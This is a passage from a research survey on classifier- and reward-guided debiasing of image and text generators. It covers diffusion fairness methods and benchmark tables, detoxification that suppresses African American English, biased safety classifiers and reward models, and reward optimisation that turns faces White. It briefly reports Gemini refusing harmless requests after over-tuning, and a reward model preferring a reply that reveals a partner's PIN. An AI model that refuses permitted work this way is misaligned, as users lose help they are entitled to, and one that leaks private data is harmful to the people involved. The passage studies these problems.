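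Ordinary attribute networks can cause the same side effect. Kim and colleagues used a classifier to steer an unconditional CelebA model towards blond hair, and the share of women varied by 39.2 points across guidance strengths. Part of this variation reflects the link between blond hair and gender in CelebA, since the range includes strength 0, where the faces have any hair colour. To reduce the shift, they retrained the classifier with a penalty that made its score distributions similar for women and men. If the two distributions are identical, raising the scores to any power favours neither group. The variation fell to 12.4 points, and image quality improved.

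### Fine-tuning with a classifier loss

Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, change the model's weights so that the ordinary prompt gives balanced images. Each training step has four parts:

1. The model generates a batch of images for a prompt such as an occupation, using the normal guidance scale.
2. A classifier estimates the attribute of each person in the batch.
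3. A loss measures how far the batch is from the target proportions.
4. The gradient of this loss passes back through the classifier and the denoising steps to the trainable weights, which change slightly to reduce the gap.

Shen and colleagues' method changes the model permanently, whereas the method of Luan and colleagues, which also works backwards through the sampling steps, adjusts only one batch. Shen and colleagues found that they had to adjust the plain gradient before they could optimise a loss on finished images. They could train on several occupations at once, and gender bias fell markedly even when they trained only five "soft tokens", artificial words whose embeddings are learned freely during training.

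The result depends on the guidance scale used in training. Kim and colleagues tested a published version, trained at a scale of 7.5, on their 33 occupations. The share of women in its images varied by 19.3 points between scales. StayFair reduced this variation to 9.4 points while leaving the average distance from an even split at about 14 points. Fine-tuning with a randomly chosen scale at each step reduced the variation to 12.0 points but raised the average distance to 16.5. Using a separate model for each scale reduced the variation only to 17.9 points, because each model had its own remaining skew.

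### Editing features found with labelled data

*Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DiffLens, which looks for individual features inside the denoiser that affect an attribute. A sparse autoencoder converts the activations of the U-Net's middle layer into a much longer list of numbers (5,120 for Stable Diffusion), only a few of which are nonzero at a time. Ideally, each number is a feature that represents one visible property. A classifier trained on labelled examples predicts the attribute, and its gradients show which features contribute most to the prediction. During sampling, DiffLens multiplies only those features by a constant. Some of the features it found correspond to short hair or a moustache. Another, a face turned to the side, affected both gender and age, so even a single feature can encode a stereotype.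 In an ablation on the CelebA-HQ generator, choosing features by how active they were instead of by the classifier's gradients made the gender skew worse than with no correction.

In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) introduce ICM, which uses probes to find which layers to edit. They generated images from prompts such as "a photo of a person", labelled them with a classifier, and trained a linear probe on each layer's activations. The most accurate probes were in the self-attention layers, where parts of the image exchange information, rather than in the cross-attention layers, which bring in the prompt. This makes sense if the prompt doesn't mention gender. ICM adds a fixed vector, taken from the probe, to the activations of two to four self-attention layers. Editing after the cross-attention layers instead left a gender FD of 0.365, compared with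 0.085 after self-attention. The neutral prompt gave too few examples of rare groups, so the researchers added prompts such as "a person with gray hair". The direction for "old" may therefore partly be a direction for grey hair.

Both methods pick a group at random for each batch and push the whole batch towards it. A user who asks for four doctors in one batch could therefore get four women or four men, even if the shares are balanced over thousands of images. The random choice also adds noise. Even if every push succeeded, the share of women across 50 batches of ten images would differ from an even split by almost six percentage points on average, an FD of about 0.08. Giving each group a fixed number of batches would remove this noise.

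### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.5

In October 2026, d'Audiffret and colleagues compared these methods with their own, Debias Anything, on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They prompted for the face of a doctor, firefighter, nurse or receptionist and generated 500 images for each occupation. They used FairFace to classify the faces by two genders, three age groups and four races, and the target was always an equal share for each group. FD is the average of the four occupations' distances from that target, so an excess of women among nurses can't cancel out an excess of men among firefighters.

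| Method | Gender FD | Gender FID | Age FD | Age FID | Race FD | Race FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.564 | 120.1 | 0.752 | 120.1 | 0.558 | 120.1 |
| Latent editing | 0.408 | 166.1 | 0.682 | 200.9 | 0.524 | 153.1 |
| Batch guidance | 0.222 | 151.7 | 0.506 | 147.7 | 0.544 | 126.9 |
| Latent direction | 0.305 | 129.4 | 0.052 | 113.8 | 0.175 | 128.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.050 | 161.5 | 0.746 | 161.5 | 0.198 | 161.5 |
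| DiffLens | 0.046 | 112.8 | 0.049 | 99.2 | 0.401 | 119.9 |
| ICM | 0.087 | 122.1 | 0.133 | 114.9 | 0.266 | 116.9 |
| Debias Anything | 0.200 | 113.8 | 0.206 | 110.6 | 0.195 | 114.7 |

"Latent direction" is an earlier method that learns a direction in the U-Net's middle layer for each attribute. Without correction, the average occupation has a gender split of about 90/10, and about 95% of the people fall into one age group. A gender FD of 0.20 means a split of about 64/36.

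Shi and colleagues produced all the baseline results except those for ICM, which Zaleska and colleagues reported themselves, so each team had its own method in the comparison. d'Audiffret and colleagues did rerun the uncorrected model and got nearly the same FDs, 0.565, 0.747 and 0.560, so at least the measurements agree. The best gender scores, such as 0.046 and 0.050, are too close to rank, because even a perfectly balanced generator would have an FD of about 0.025 with 500 images per prompt.

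FID is hard to interpret here because the reference images are FFHQ portraits. Pictures of firefighters in helmets should differ from those portraits, and a method could lower its FID by making firefighters look more like ordinary people. DiffLens's FID of 99.2 for age may partly reflect children and old people, who also appear in FFHQ. A separate score for how well images fit the prompt hardly changed for any method, so there is no sign that the uniforms disappeared. It is harder to attribute a 40-point rise in FID, as with fine-tuning, to the reference images alone.

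The test also covered only four occupations. Fine-tuning's gender FD of 0.050 means it was about 3.5 points from an even split, but Kim and colleagues found an average of 13.7 points across 33 occupations with the version they tested at the same guidance scale. They used a different classifier and smaller samples, and the smaller samples alone would add about four points of noise to a balanced model's result. The rest of the difference suggests near-perfect balance on four prompts doesn't extend to occupations in general.

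### Why success on one attribute does not carry over

Fine-tuning probably failed on age because Shi and colleagues tested a model trained to balance only gender and race. The FID is identical for all three attributes, so they evaluated a single fine-tuned model. Shen and colleagues report that their fine-tuning method can control age, and they demonstrated it with a target of 75% young and 25% old, together with balanced gender and race. A model that met that target would have an age FD of at most 0.54 in this comparison, however the classifier divided the 75% between its two younger groups. The measured FD is 0.746, almost the same as without correction. If the tested model wasn't trained on age, this result shows that balancing gender and race has little effect on age, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning can't change age.

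Methods that edit features have to find the features for each attribute separately, and the search can work for one attribute but fail for another. DiffLens nearly balanced gender and age but left a race FD of 0.401, and Shi and colleagues say that precisely identifying some racial features remains an open problem. Success on one generator also doesn't carry over to another. On the CelebA-HQ generator, DiffLens reduced the age FD only from 0.592 to 0.401. Latent editing balanced gender almost perfectly on that generator but left a gender FD of 0.408 on Stable Diffusion.

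The steering strength also needs tuning for each attribute. ICM's age FD is 0.133 in the main results but 0.273 in the comparison of attention layers, which used the same kind of steering with apparently different settings. Debias Anything used one strength for all three attributes and got an average FD of about 0.20 on each. These averages are the most even in the table, but they are far from balance, and the results differ greatly between occupations.

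Some of the remaining gap for age may come from the categories. FairFace's youngest group ends at 19, while "a photo of a young person" probably suggests someone in their twenties. Guidance could then produce a person who fits that description, and FairFace would still classify them as an adult.

### Male nurses

Debias Anything balanced gender well for two of the four occupations and poorly for the other two. The default shares in this table come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and cover the four wordings mentioned at the start.

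| Prompt | Women by default | Women after guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 4–58% | 51% |
| Firefighter | 1–16% | 57% |
| Nurse | 100% | 71% |
| Receptionist | 99.8–100% | 77% |

d'Audiffret and colleagues explain this by what the model draws on its own. Guidance makes some of the model's possible images more likely, so it can easily produce more female doctors, who already appear, but has little to work with for male nurses. Their adapter learned from the model's own pictures of these jobs and had seen almost no male nurses either. Methods that edit features or weights got further, which fits this account, since they change what the model computes.

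The firefighter results complicate this explanation, because under some wordings only 1% of the firefighters were women by default, yet guidance raised their share to slightly over half. Another likely factor is classifier-free guidance, which ran at a scale of 7.5 in this test. If the model associates nurses with women this strongly, the prompt pushes every partly generated image of a nurse towards a woman's face, while the attribute guidance pushes half of them towards a man's. Kim and colleagues saw a similar conflict in Fair Diffusion, which assigns each image a gender and adds text guidance towards it. At high guidance scales, the prompt overrode the assigned gender. Repeating the nurse experiment at a lower guidance scale would show how much classifier-free guidance contributes.

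Stable Diffusion can draw male nurses if the prompt asks for them. Shi and colleagues relied on this when they generated training images from prompts that name both a group and an occupation. Explicit text also works well as a correction. Fair Diffusion's average distance from an even split was 5.4 points across the five guidance scales, and 3.8 with StayFair added, compared with 14 points for the fine-tuned model. But someone has to decide the gender of each image beforehand, and a text instruction can change more than the person's gender.

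### Newer and closed models

Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022, and the evidence on newer models is much weaker. Zaleska and colleagues tried ICM on two of them but report no FD for either. For SANA, they show sample images of gender steering. For SDXL, they steered 100 pictures of "the USA president" towards Barack Obama. Editing the 20 best layers worked for 83% of the pictures, while editing all 70 worked for 91% but changed the rest of the image much more. This shows that the probes find useful layers in a larger model, but it doesn't show that ICM can balance one. The best measurements here on a recent generator are StayFair's results on FLUX.2, which concern stability across scales.

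None of these methods works on a commercial model that accepts only text. For such models, *DebiasPI* (Bonna, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt to control which groups appear. The researchers first asked DALL·E 3 to illustrate 200 invented headlines about career success that didn't mention gender or race, and 98.5% of the main characters were men. Their method gives the model a list of groups with the number of images still needed for each. The model picks a group and draws the person, and the program lowers that group's count by one. Once a count reaches zero, the model may no longer choose that group.

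The counting helps the method meet its targets. When Bonna and colleagues only listed "male" and "female" as options, 71% of the people were men. Asking for 50% of each lowered this to 56%. With counting, a target of 90% women gave exactly 45 women and five men, and an external classifier confirmed the result. The race experiment was less exact than the paper suggests. With a target of 90% White people, the paper lists 40 out of 50, or 80%.

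DebiasPI can label each image using either a classifier or the image model's own report of what it drew. Relying on the model's report is risky because the count reaches its target whether or not the images match the labels. Balancing one attribute can also shift others. Balancing nine racial categories brought gender close to even, at 52% men, but a run of 50 images produced only medium brown skin tones. Even with a target skewed heavily towards light skin, DALL·E 3 never produced the four palest shades on a ten-step scale.

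### Who should appear

Even a perfect FD is worth little if the target is poorly chosen. In the Stable Diffusion comparison, the age target is one third each for people under 20, from 20 to 59, and 60 or over. DiffLens could only reach its excellent age FD of 0.049 if FairFace classified nearly a third of the doctors, nurses, firefighters and receptionists as under 20. Few people who ask for a picture of a doctor want a teenager in a third of the results. The target doesn't have to be equal shares, and Shen and colleagues use 75% young and 25% old, but somebody still has to choose it. d'Audiffret and colleagues say that their method can enforce a chosen distribution but "says nothing about which distribution is fair".

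Some prompts also leave nothing to balance. A quota of half women would contradict the prompt "a male nurse." A prompt about a particular historical group may determine gender or race without mentioning either. An attribute network can't detect this because its input is only the image or the activations, so a separate step has to check the prompt to determine whether the correction applies.

In February 2024, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people after it had produced historically inaccurate ones. Google explained that month that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for prompts that clearly should not show a range. The model had also become more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests. Google did not report using guidance from an attribute network, so the episode is not evidence against that technique. But any of the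 methods above would produce the same error if an operator applied one target to every prompt.

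## Balancing and detoxifying text with classifiers

Classifiers can steer text as well as images. A language model writes one word at a time (strictly, one token, which can be part of a word). At each step it gives every possible next word a probability, and the sampler draws one. To steer the text towards an attribute *a*, such as "not toxic", the sampler first multiplies each word's probability by a classifier's probability that the text has this attribute once the word is added:

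$$\tilde p(v\mid h)\;\propto\;p(v\mid h)\;p(a\mid h,v)^{\,\omega}$$

Here *h* is the text so far, *v* is a candidate for the next word and ω is the guidance strength. Suppose two continuations are equally likely, and the classifier scores them 0.9 and 0.6 for "not toxic". At strength 1, the sampler picks the first one 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60% of the time. At strength 5, the ratio between the scores grows from 1.5 to 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6, and the sampler picks the first one 88% of the time. If neither continuation is toxic, the steering still makes the second kind of text rarer without preventing any harm.

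A score of 0.6 is correct if 40% of the texts that begin this way turn out toxic. If every score is correct, strength 1 has the same effect as writing many complete texts and throwing away the toxic ones. But a classifier that gives low scores to a group's harmless language makes that language rarer. Suppose 10% of the possible continuations are in a dialect that scores 0.6, and the rest score 0.9. Strength 1 lowers the dialect's share to 7%, and strength 5 to 1.4%.

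Two methods from around 2020 made this kind of steering popular. PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models) trains a small classifier on the language model's internal activations and shifts them along the classifier's gradient before each word, much as batch guidance does in a diffusion model. GeDi gets its scores from a second, smaller language model, which can score all candidate words at once. Both are now mainly of historical interest. Developers of current chatbots rely more on fine-tuning and on separate safety classifiers that check the model's inputs and outputs.

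### What detoxified models lost

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured how such steering affects harmless text. They detoxified GPT-2 medium, an OpenAI model from 2019, with four methods: PPLM, GeDi, fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, and a filter that generated ten continuations and kept the one a classifier scored as least toxic. All four used the same set of online comments, which crowdworkers had labelled for toxicity.

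The first test used perplexity, the inverse of the geometric average probability that a model gives to each word of a text. A higher perplexity means the model predicts the text less well. The researchers took tweets in African American English and versions of the same tweets that people had rewritten in mainstream American English. They also collected 1,000 tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". For all three sets, they kept only tweets that Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, rated as harmless.

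PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the mainstream tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minority identities. With GeDi, stronger guidance widened the gap between dialects. Perplexity on African American English was about three times that on mainstream English before steering, and almost 400 times under strong steering.

The factor of 400 is a poor measure of how much worse the writing became. Strength is an exponent in the formula, so a modest, constant difference in scores produces a ratio that grows exponentially as strength increases. At GeDi's default strength of 30, perplexity was nearly infinite, and Xu and colleagues used a strength of 0.3 for their main comparison.

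They therefore also had people judge the writing. Each model continued the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect. For each example, three crowdworkers compared a detoxified continuation with one from the original GPT-2. Every method reduced toxicity but usually also lowered quality, and the loss of quality was consistently greater for African American English. The largest difference was in staying on topic, where raters preferred GeDi's continuations half as often for African American English prompts as for mainstream ones. GPT-2's own weakness in the dialect can't easily explain this, because the unsteered model continued the same prompts. The evidence on identity terms is more limited, since the researchers tested them only with perplexity.

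### How harmless words get low scores

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the toxicity labels, because crowdworkers who don't know African American English often mistake it for rudeness. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) summarises the earlier evidence. Sap and others found in 2019 that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Annotators called such tweets offensive less often when they knew the likely dialect, so part of the bias came from their assumptions. In the same year, Davidson and others found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

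Sentences with identity terms can get low "not toxic" scores even if every training label is correct. Many toxic comments attack minorities, so words for minorities are more common in toxic comments than in others. Suppose 5% of comments are toxic, and "gay" appears in 10% of the toxic comments but only 1% of the rest. About a third of the comments containing the word are then toxic. A classifier that relies on the word alone gives any sentence containing it a "not toxic" score of about 0.66, including "my brother is gay". That score may be fair for an angry comment section, but it is too low for a language model that writes mostly harmless sentences about gay people. The weighting rule has the same weakness when a classifier's training data differ from the generator's output.

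All four detoxification methods used these labels and had the same side effects, which fits this explanation. But Xu and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with better labels. Some of the damage may also come from testing the methods on tweets when they had learned from online comments.

### Where the raters saw no gap

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) compared automatic toxicity scores with human ratings. The team trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model on web pages and tried three ways to reduce its toxicity: using PPLM, rejecting toxic outputs, and filtering the training data with Perspective API. The strictest filter kept only 22% of the documents.

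To compare dialects, they used tweets as prompts for the original model and for one trained on the most strictly filtered data. This part of the study therefore tests a training filter, like the one that removed too many women from DALL·E 2's data, rather than steering during generation. The automatic measure in the table is the share of prompts for which Perspective API scored at least one of 25 continuations above 0.5 for toxicity. The human measure is the average share of raters who called a continuation toxic.

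| Prompts | Automatic, original | Automatic, filtered | Human, original | Human, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | 72% | 22% | 11% | 2% |
| Mainstream English | 59% | 14% | 10% | 4% |

The filter reduced toxicity by both measures. The automatic scores showed more toxicity after African American English prompts, before and after filtering, while the human ratings were similar for both dialects. But with only 100 continuations per cell, the human ratings are consistent with a gap of up to about ten points for the original model. The measures also differ in that the automatic score takes the worst of 25 continuations, while the human ratings are averaged over single ones. The human ratings are a reason to doubt the gap in the automatic scores, but some of it may be real.

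After strong detoxification, raters judged most of the continuations with high toxicity scores to be harmless. In the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering the automatic score further would mainly remove harmless sentences, many of them about gay people.

The filtered models also became worse at predicting text by and about some groups. The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors equally well, but the filtered ones did worse on those about actresses. They also lost more accuracy on African American English than on mainstream English, and more on text about Hispanic Americans than on text about European Americans.

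A small change in prediction accuracy doesn't prove that a method is fair, however. Welbl and colleagues show that rejecting outputs can raise the average loss per word (the logarithm of perplexity) by at most

$$-\frac{\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

where ε is the lowest acceptance rate for any text and *n* is the text's length in words. Take a model that writes about women half the time, and a filter that accepts everything else but only one in a hundred of those texts. The share of texts about women falls from 50% to 1%. Yet for texts of 100 words the loss rises by less than 0.05, while the strictest training filter raised the loss on even the least toxic documents by 0.17. Counting who appears in the output would reveal the change immediately.

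### Asking for half the biographies to be about women

Unlike toxicity, which can be judged one text at a time, balance can only be measured across many texts. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) built a method for controlling properties of this kind. After they fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia biographies, only 7.4% of the biographies it wrote were about women. They then set a target of 50%.

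A reward for each biography about a woman can't express this target, because the model would earn the most by writing about nobody else. The method instead aims for the distribution that the weighting rule defines, the closest one to the original model *a*(*x*) that meets the target. It can be written as

$$p(x)\;\propto\;a(x)\,e^{\lambda\,\varphi(x)}$$

where φ(*x*) is 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 otherwise. The correction weight is 0.5 / 0.074 = 6.8 for women and 0.5 / 0.926 = 0.54 for men, so *e*^λ should equal their ratio, about 12.5. With several targets there is one λ for each, and the researchers fit them to the weighted shares in a large sample of texts, as PromptGen does with faces.

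The formula assigns a weight to each finished text but doesn't provide a way to generate text word by word. To do that, Khalifa and colleagues train a copy of the model. They draw texts, weight each by how much more common it should be, and raise its probability accordingly. At first they draw the texts from the original model, which rarely writes about women. Whenever the copy gets closer to the wanted distribution, they draw texts from it instead, so useful examples become more common during training.

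The trained model wrote about women in 35.6% of its biographies according to the paper's text, or 36.7% according to its results table. Either figure is almost five times the original share, but 13 to 14 points short of the target. Part of the shortfall may have arisen before training. The researchers stopped adjusting λ once the squared gap between the weighted share and the target was below 0.01, which allows a miss of up to ten percentage points. The distribution that the model learned to imitate may therefore have contained only about 40% women. A stricter stopping rule would take little effort to try.

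They also set targets for four professions at once. The share of scientists rose from 1.5% to about 20%, with a target of 40%, and artists reached 31.6%, also with a target of 40%. Business people and athletes both ended within two points of their 10% targets. In the hardest tests, every biography had to be about one profession and half of them about women:

| Profession | Default share | Share reached (target 100%) | Women (target 50%) |
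|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 17.5% | 92.9% | 31.9% |
| Art | 11.4% | 88.6% | 36.6% |
| Business | 10.1% | 82.4% | 37.7% |
| Science | 1.2% | 74.7% | 28.8% |

Results were worst on both targets for science, the rarest profession. If gender and profession were independent in the original model, only about one biography in 1,100 would be about a female scientist, so training would start with very few examples.

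The experiments also show why staying close to the original distribution matters. When the target was "very positive" text, a version that only maximised the formula's value wrote "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" in all 10,000 samples. A model fine-tuned with a common method that penalises departures from the original wrote the same sentence 4,418 times. The distributional method produced varied sentences, although not all of them met the target.

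### Safety classifiers in 2026

The models in these experiments are old, and Perspective API is being retired. Newer safety classifiers still make many of the same mistakes, though not all in the same direction.

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested filters that check prompts for image generators. A language model translated 4,616 prompts into five English dialects. NSFW-T, an open-source filter, flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. The rate hardly changed for Indian English and fell for Jamaican English. Random typos that moved the prompts equally far in a text encoder's embedding space had almost no effect, so unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain the increases.

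OpenAI's moderation service, by contrast, flagged almost no harmless prompts in any dialect but missed more of the harmful ones, detecting 30.0% in standard English and about 27% in African American English. Steering with such a classifier would suppress harmless dialect less but let more harmful text through.

This study also includes the retraining experiment that was missing in 2021, though for a related cause of bias. When the researchers trained a filter only on standard English, its false alarm rates in the dialects differed from the standard English rate by 11.5 points on average. Training on equal amounts of all six varieties eliminated the difference, and even 1% of dialect prompts in the training data reduced it to about 0.1 points. But the test was easy, because the harmful prompts came from a safety benchmark and the harmless ones from photo captions, and the balanced filter told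 them apart almost perfectly. The labels were also the same for every dialect, so the experiment shows the effect of missing examples, not of annotators who misjudge a dialect.

Classifiers also still flag mentions of some groups more often than mentions of others. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), tested three guardrails, which are language models trained to detect unsafe content. Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% and 43.6%. Both also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Every sentence had already triggered at least one filter for training data, so these rates are far higher than one would expect for ordinary text. In a separate sample of 500 sentences, two annotators would have kept 91.3% of the sentences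 the guardrails flagged, but the sample deliberately included many cases on which the systems disagreed.

General-purpose models used as moderators can make the same error. In an example from *Safety-Flag* (2026), a person writes that coming out to their parents was hard but freeing. Two of three small open models flagged the sentence.

Reclaimed slurs are harder still, since the same word can be an insult or a sign of solidarity. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, compared eight language models and moderation systems, most of them from about 2024, with the judgements of community members on 300 posts. Overall agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the slur reclaimed in Black communities, no system exceeded 0.04. Some of the disagreement may be about the author rather than the words, because the annotators had to assume that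 the author belonged to the group.

Telling a system that reclaimed language is allowed helped only partly. When Chance and Chang added a sentence saying this to ShieldGemma's instructions, its average violation score fell by 0.13 on reclaimed uses but also by 0.06 on derogatory ones. Two of the systems, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, couldn't take such instructions.

### Dialect in reward models

Reward models influence text earlier, during fine-tuning. A reward model scores a chatbot's possible replies, usually by predicting which one people would prefer, and developers fine-tune the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies. They normally add a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. The ideal result of this trade-off multiplies the probability of a reply with reward *r* by *e*^(*r*/β), so a small β turns slight differences in reward into large differences in probability,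 as a high guidance strength does. With β = 0.05, if one reply scores 0.1 higher than another, fine-tuning multiplies its probability relative to the other by 7.4.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. They translated the prompts and replies into African American English using rules checked by speakers of the dialect. All 17 models then picked the better reply less often, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One model correctly chose a refusal when the question about a partner's iPhone PIN was in mainstream English, but chose "1234" when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

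All 17 models also gave the translated replies lower scores than the originals, but it is less clear that the dialect was the cause. Speakers had rated the naturalness of one part of the translation method at only 3 out of 5, and a reward model should score natural text higher than awkward text. On pairs of texts written by people, six models gave higher scores to mainstream English, nine gave higher scores to African American English and two showed no clear difference. Those texts were mostly tweets without prompts, which reward models aren't designed to score, so neither test establishes whether the dialect itself lowers scores.

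Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, varied the dialect of the question and kept the answer the same. Eight of ten reward models scored the two versions significantly differently, but the effects were small and their direction depended on the task. On average, the models gave higher scores to standard English on algorithm problems and to African American English on logic and planning problems. Single words typical of a dialect scored higher than words found only in standard English. The scores look more unreliable than consistently biased against dialect, and a fixed bonus for dialect would make the scores worse on some tasks.

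Neither study trained a chatbot with these reward models, so it is unknown how much of their bias would reach its replies. The most consistent result was that, when Mire and colleagues gave the models a prompt in African American English, all 17 scored a reply in mainstream English higher than its translation into the dialect. Training on these scores could teach a chatbot to answer every user in mainstream English. Some speakers of African American English may prefer this, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which such speakers rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

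## When the scoring network has its own preferences: image reward models

Image reward models, like those for text, predict which results people would prefer. They score a picture, usually along with its prompt. PickScore learned from web app users' choices between two pictures, while ImageReward and HPS (Human Preference Score) learned from people's rankings of several. These models can steer a generator as an attribute network does, by passing a gradient back to the image. Developers build them to judge quality, not to change who appears in a picture, so any such change shows what the associations inside a scoring network do under optimisation. The studies of dialect in text reward models measured only the scores, but for images researchers have also measured the output.

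Tuning with these scores is common. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) checked the documentation of all 18 models on a public leaderboard of open image generators in August 2026. Ten had been tuned for human preferences in some way, three had not, and the documentation for the other five was inconclusive. PickScore dates from 2023, but *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) still uses it, alongside a newer reward model trained on about five million votes.

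### Faces that turned White

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested what happens to race and gender when a generator maximises such a score. They used ReNO, a method for generators that turn noise into an image in a single step. ReNO leaves the generator's weights alone and adjusts the starting noise ε by gradient ascent:

$$x=G(\varepsilon,p),\qquad \varepsilon' \;=\; \varepsilon+\eta\,\lambda\,\nabla_{\varepsilon}R(x,p)+\eta\,\nabla_{\varepsilon}K(\varepsilon)$$

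Here *x* is the image that the generator *G* makes from the noise and the prompt *p*, ε′ is the adjusted noise, *R* is the reward model's score, λ is the weight of that score and η is the step size. The term *K* keeps the noise close to the kind the generator was trained on. This is much like choosing latent codes for a GAN, except that the choice is based on a quality score.

The prompts named an occupation but no race or gender, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". Generators rarely produce varied people from such prompts, so the researchers first searched for starting noise that would produce, for example, an Asian woman. They then ran ReNO for 100 steps on three generators and compared the faces before and after.

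After optimisation with ImageReward, 76.1% of the faces that weren't White at the start counted as White. The share was 89.2% with HPS and 36.2% with CLIP, used here to score how well the picture fits the prompt. Nearly all White faces stayed White. More than 39% of the images of women counted as images of men after optimisation with ImageReward, and more than 26% with CLIP.

The three percentages don't rank the networks by bias. ReNO gives each score its own default weight, from 0.01 for CLIP to 5 for HPS, because the scores have different scales. Some networks may therefore have had more influence on the images than others.

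### Did the score cause the change?

The result also has a less interesting explanation. The search for starting noise took 400 steps, and noise that yields an Asian woman from a neutral prompt may be unusual and fragile. Almost any disturbance could then return the picture to the generator's default, which for many occupations is a White person.

Abdel Magid and colleagues also reversed the objective (λ = −1), so that the same procedure lowered the score. If any disturbance were enough to turn faces White, these runs should have done so too. Instead, Black, Latino and Asian faces kept their classification more often, and with HPS and ImageReward the classifier relabeled some other faces as Black. The direction of the optimization evidently matters. It is less certain that the score depends on race itself, because low-scoring images may also be darker, and the classifier could mistake poor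 lighting for darker skin.

Their neutral control, Incompression, replaces the reward model with a formula for the amount of fine detail in small blocks of pixels. (The main text describes it as increasing this detail, but the formula in the supplement decreases it.) The formula involves no training on pictures of people, so any drift it causes comes from the generator and the optimiser. Only drift beyond that level can be attributed to a reward model. The percentages above are totals that include this baseline drift.

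The classifier that judged race is a bigger worry. It averages CLIP's embeddings of real portraits for each combination of self-reported race and gender, then assigns each generated face to the nearest average. HPS and PickScore are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, and the search for starting noise also used CLIP. A picture could therefore move towards the "White" average in CLIP's embedding space without looking White to a person.

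CLIP is normally good at this task. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön tested it on 1,832 generated faces whose prompts had specified race and gender, and it got the race right for 95.3% of them. But they matched faces to text labels rather than to averaged photographs, left out Latino faces because classifiers often confuse them with others, and used images that had not been optimised for a score.

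Even so, classifier error is unlikely to explain most of the effect. Under both ImageReward and HPS, more than 80% of the Black faces were classified as White after optimisation, and confusion between Latino and White faces can't account for that. ImageReward also builds on a different network, BLIP, so its result doesn't come from using CLIP to both score and classify the faces. Having people label a few hundred of the optimised faces would give a better estimate of the effect's size.

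### More sexualised images of women

In a separate experiment, the prompts did name a gender and often a race, as in "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". Optimising for PickScore raised the share of sexualised images by 19 percentage points for women and 7 points for men. PickScore with PixArt-α had the largest increase of any pairing of reward model and generator, at 25 points.

Abdel Magid and colleagues counted an image as sexualised if a safety classifier rated it anything other than "neutral". Leu and colleagues found in their audit of image filters that detectors of this kind often flag harmless pictures of women. But Abdel Magid and colleagues compared each picture with its own starting version, so a constant rate of false alarms would cancel out. They also measured how much of the visible person was bare skin, using a network that separates skin from clothes and hair.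 By that measure too, the increase was 2.3 times as large for women as for men.

The paper doesn't establish why PickScore does this. One possible cause is how its training data was collected. Anonymous users wrote their own prompts and voted on the results, so sexualised pictures of women may have won more than their share of comparisons.

### Scoring pictures that differ only in the person

To look for the cause in the scores, Abdel Magid and colleagues used three collections of matched images, in which race and gender vary while pose, clothing and setting stay roughly the same. They scored every image with the same prompt and compared the scores within each matched set.

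HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest on average, even for prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person". An association between White faces and good qualities therefore doesn't explain their ranking. VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model to score how well a picture fits its description, did show that association, ranking images of White people highest for positive descriptions and much lower for negative ones.

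Gender mattered most when the prompt named an occupation. Men's faces scored higher for jobs that mostly men hold in the United States, and women's faces for jobs that mostly women hold. Men's faces also scored higher for a substantial number of jobs with a female majority, but women's faces did not score higher for jobs with a male majority. Gender had a weaker effect in pictures with uniforms and workplaces, presumably because these also indicated the job.

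Even a small gap in scores between groups can visibly skew which images are selected. Suppose a generator produces two groups equally often, scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1, and one group's average is 0.2 higher. If an operator generates four images and keeps the one with the highest score, that image comes from the favoured group 55% of the time. With 100 images, the share rises to 62%. Gradient ascent can reach scores that random sampling would almost never find, so its effect can be even larger.

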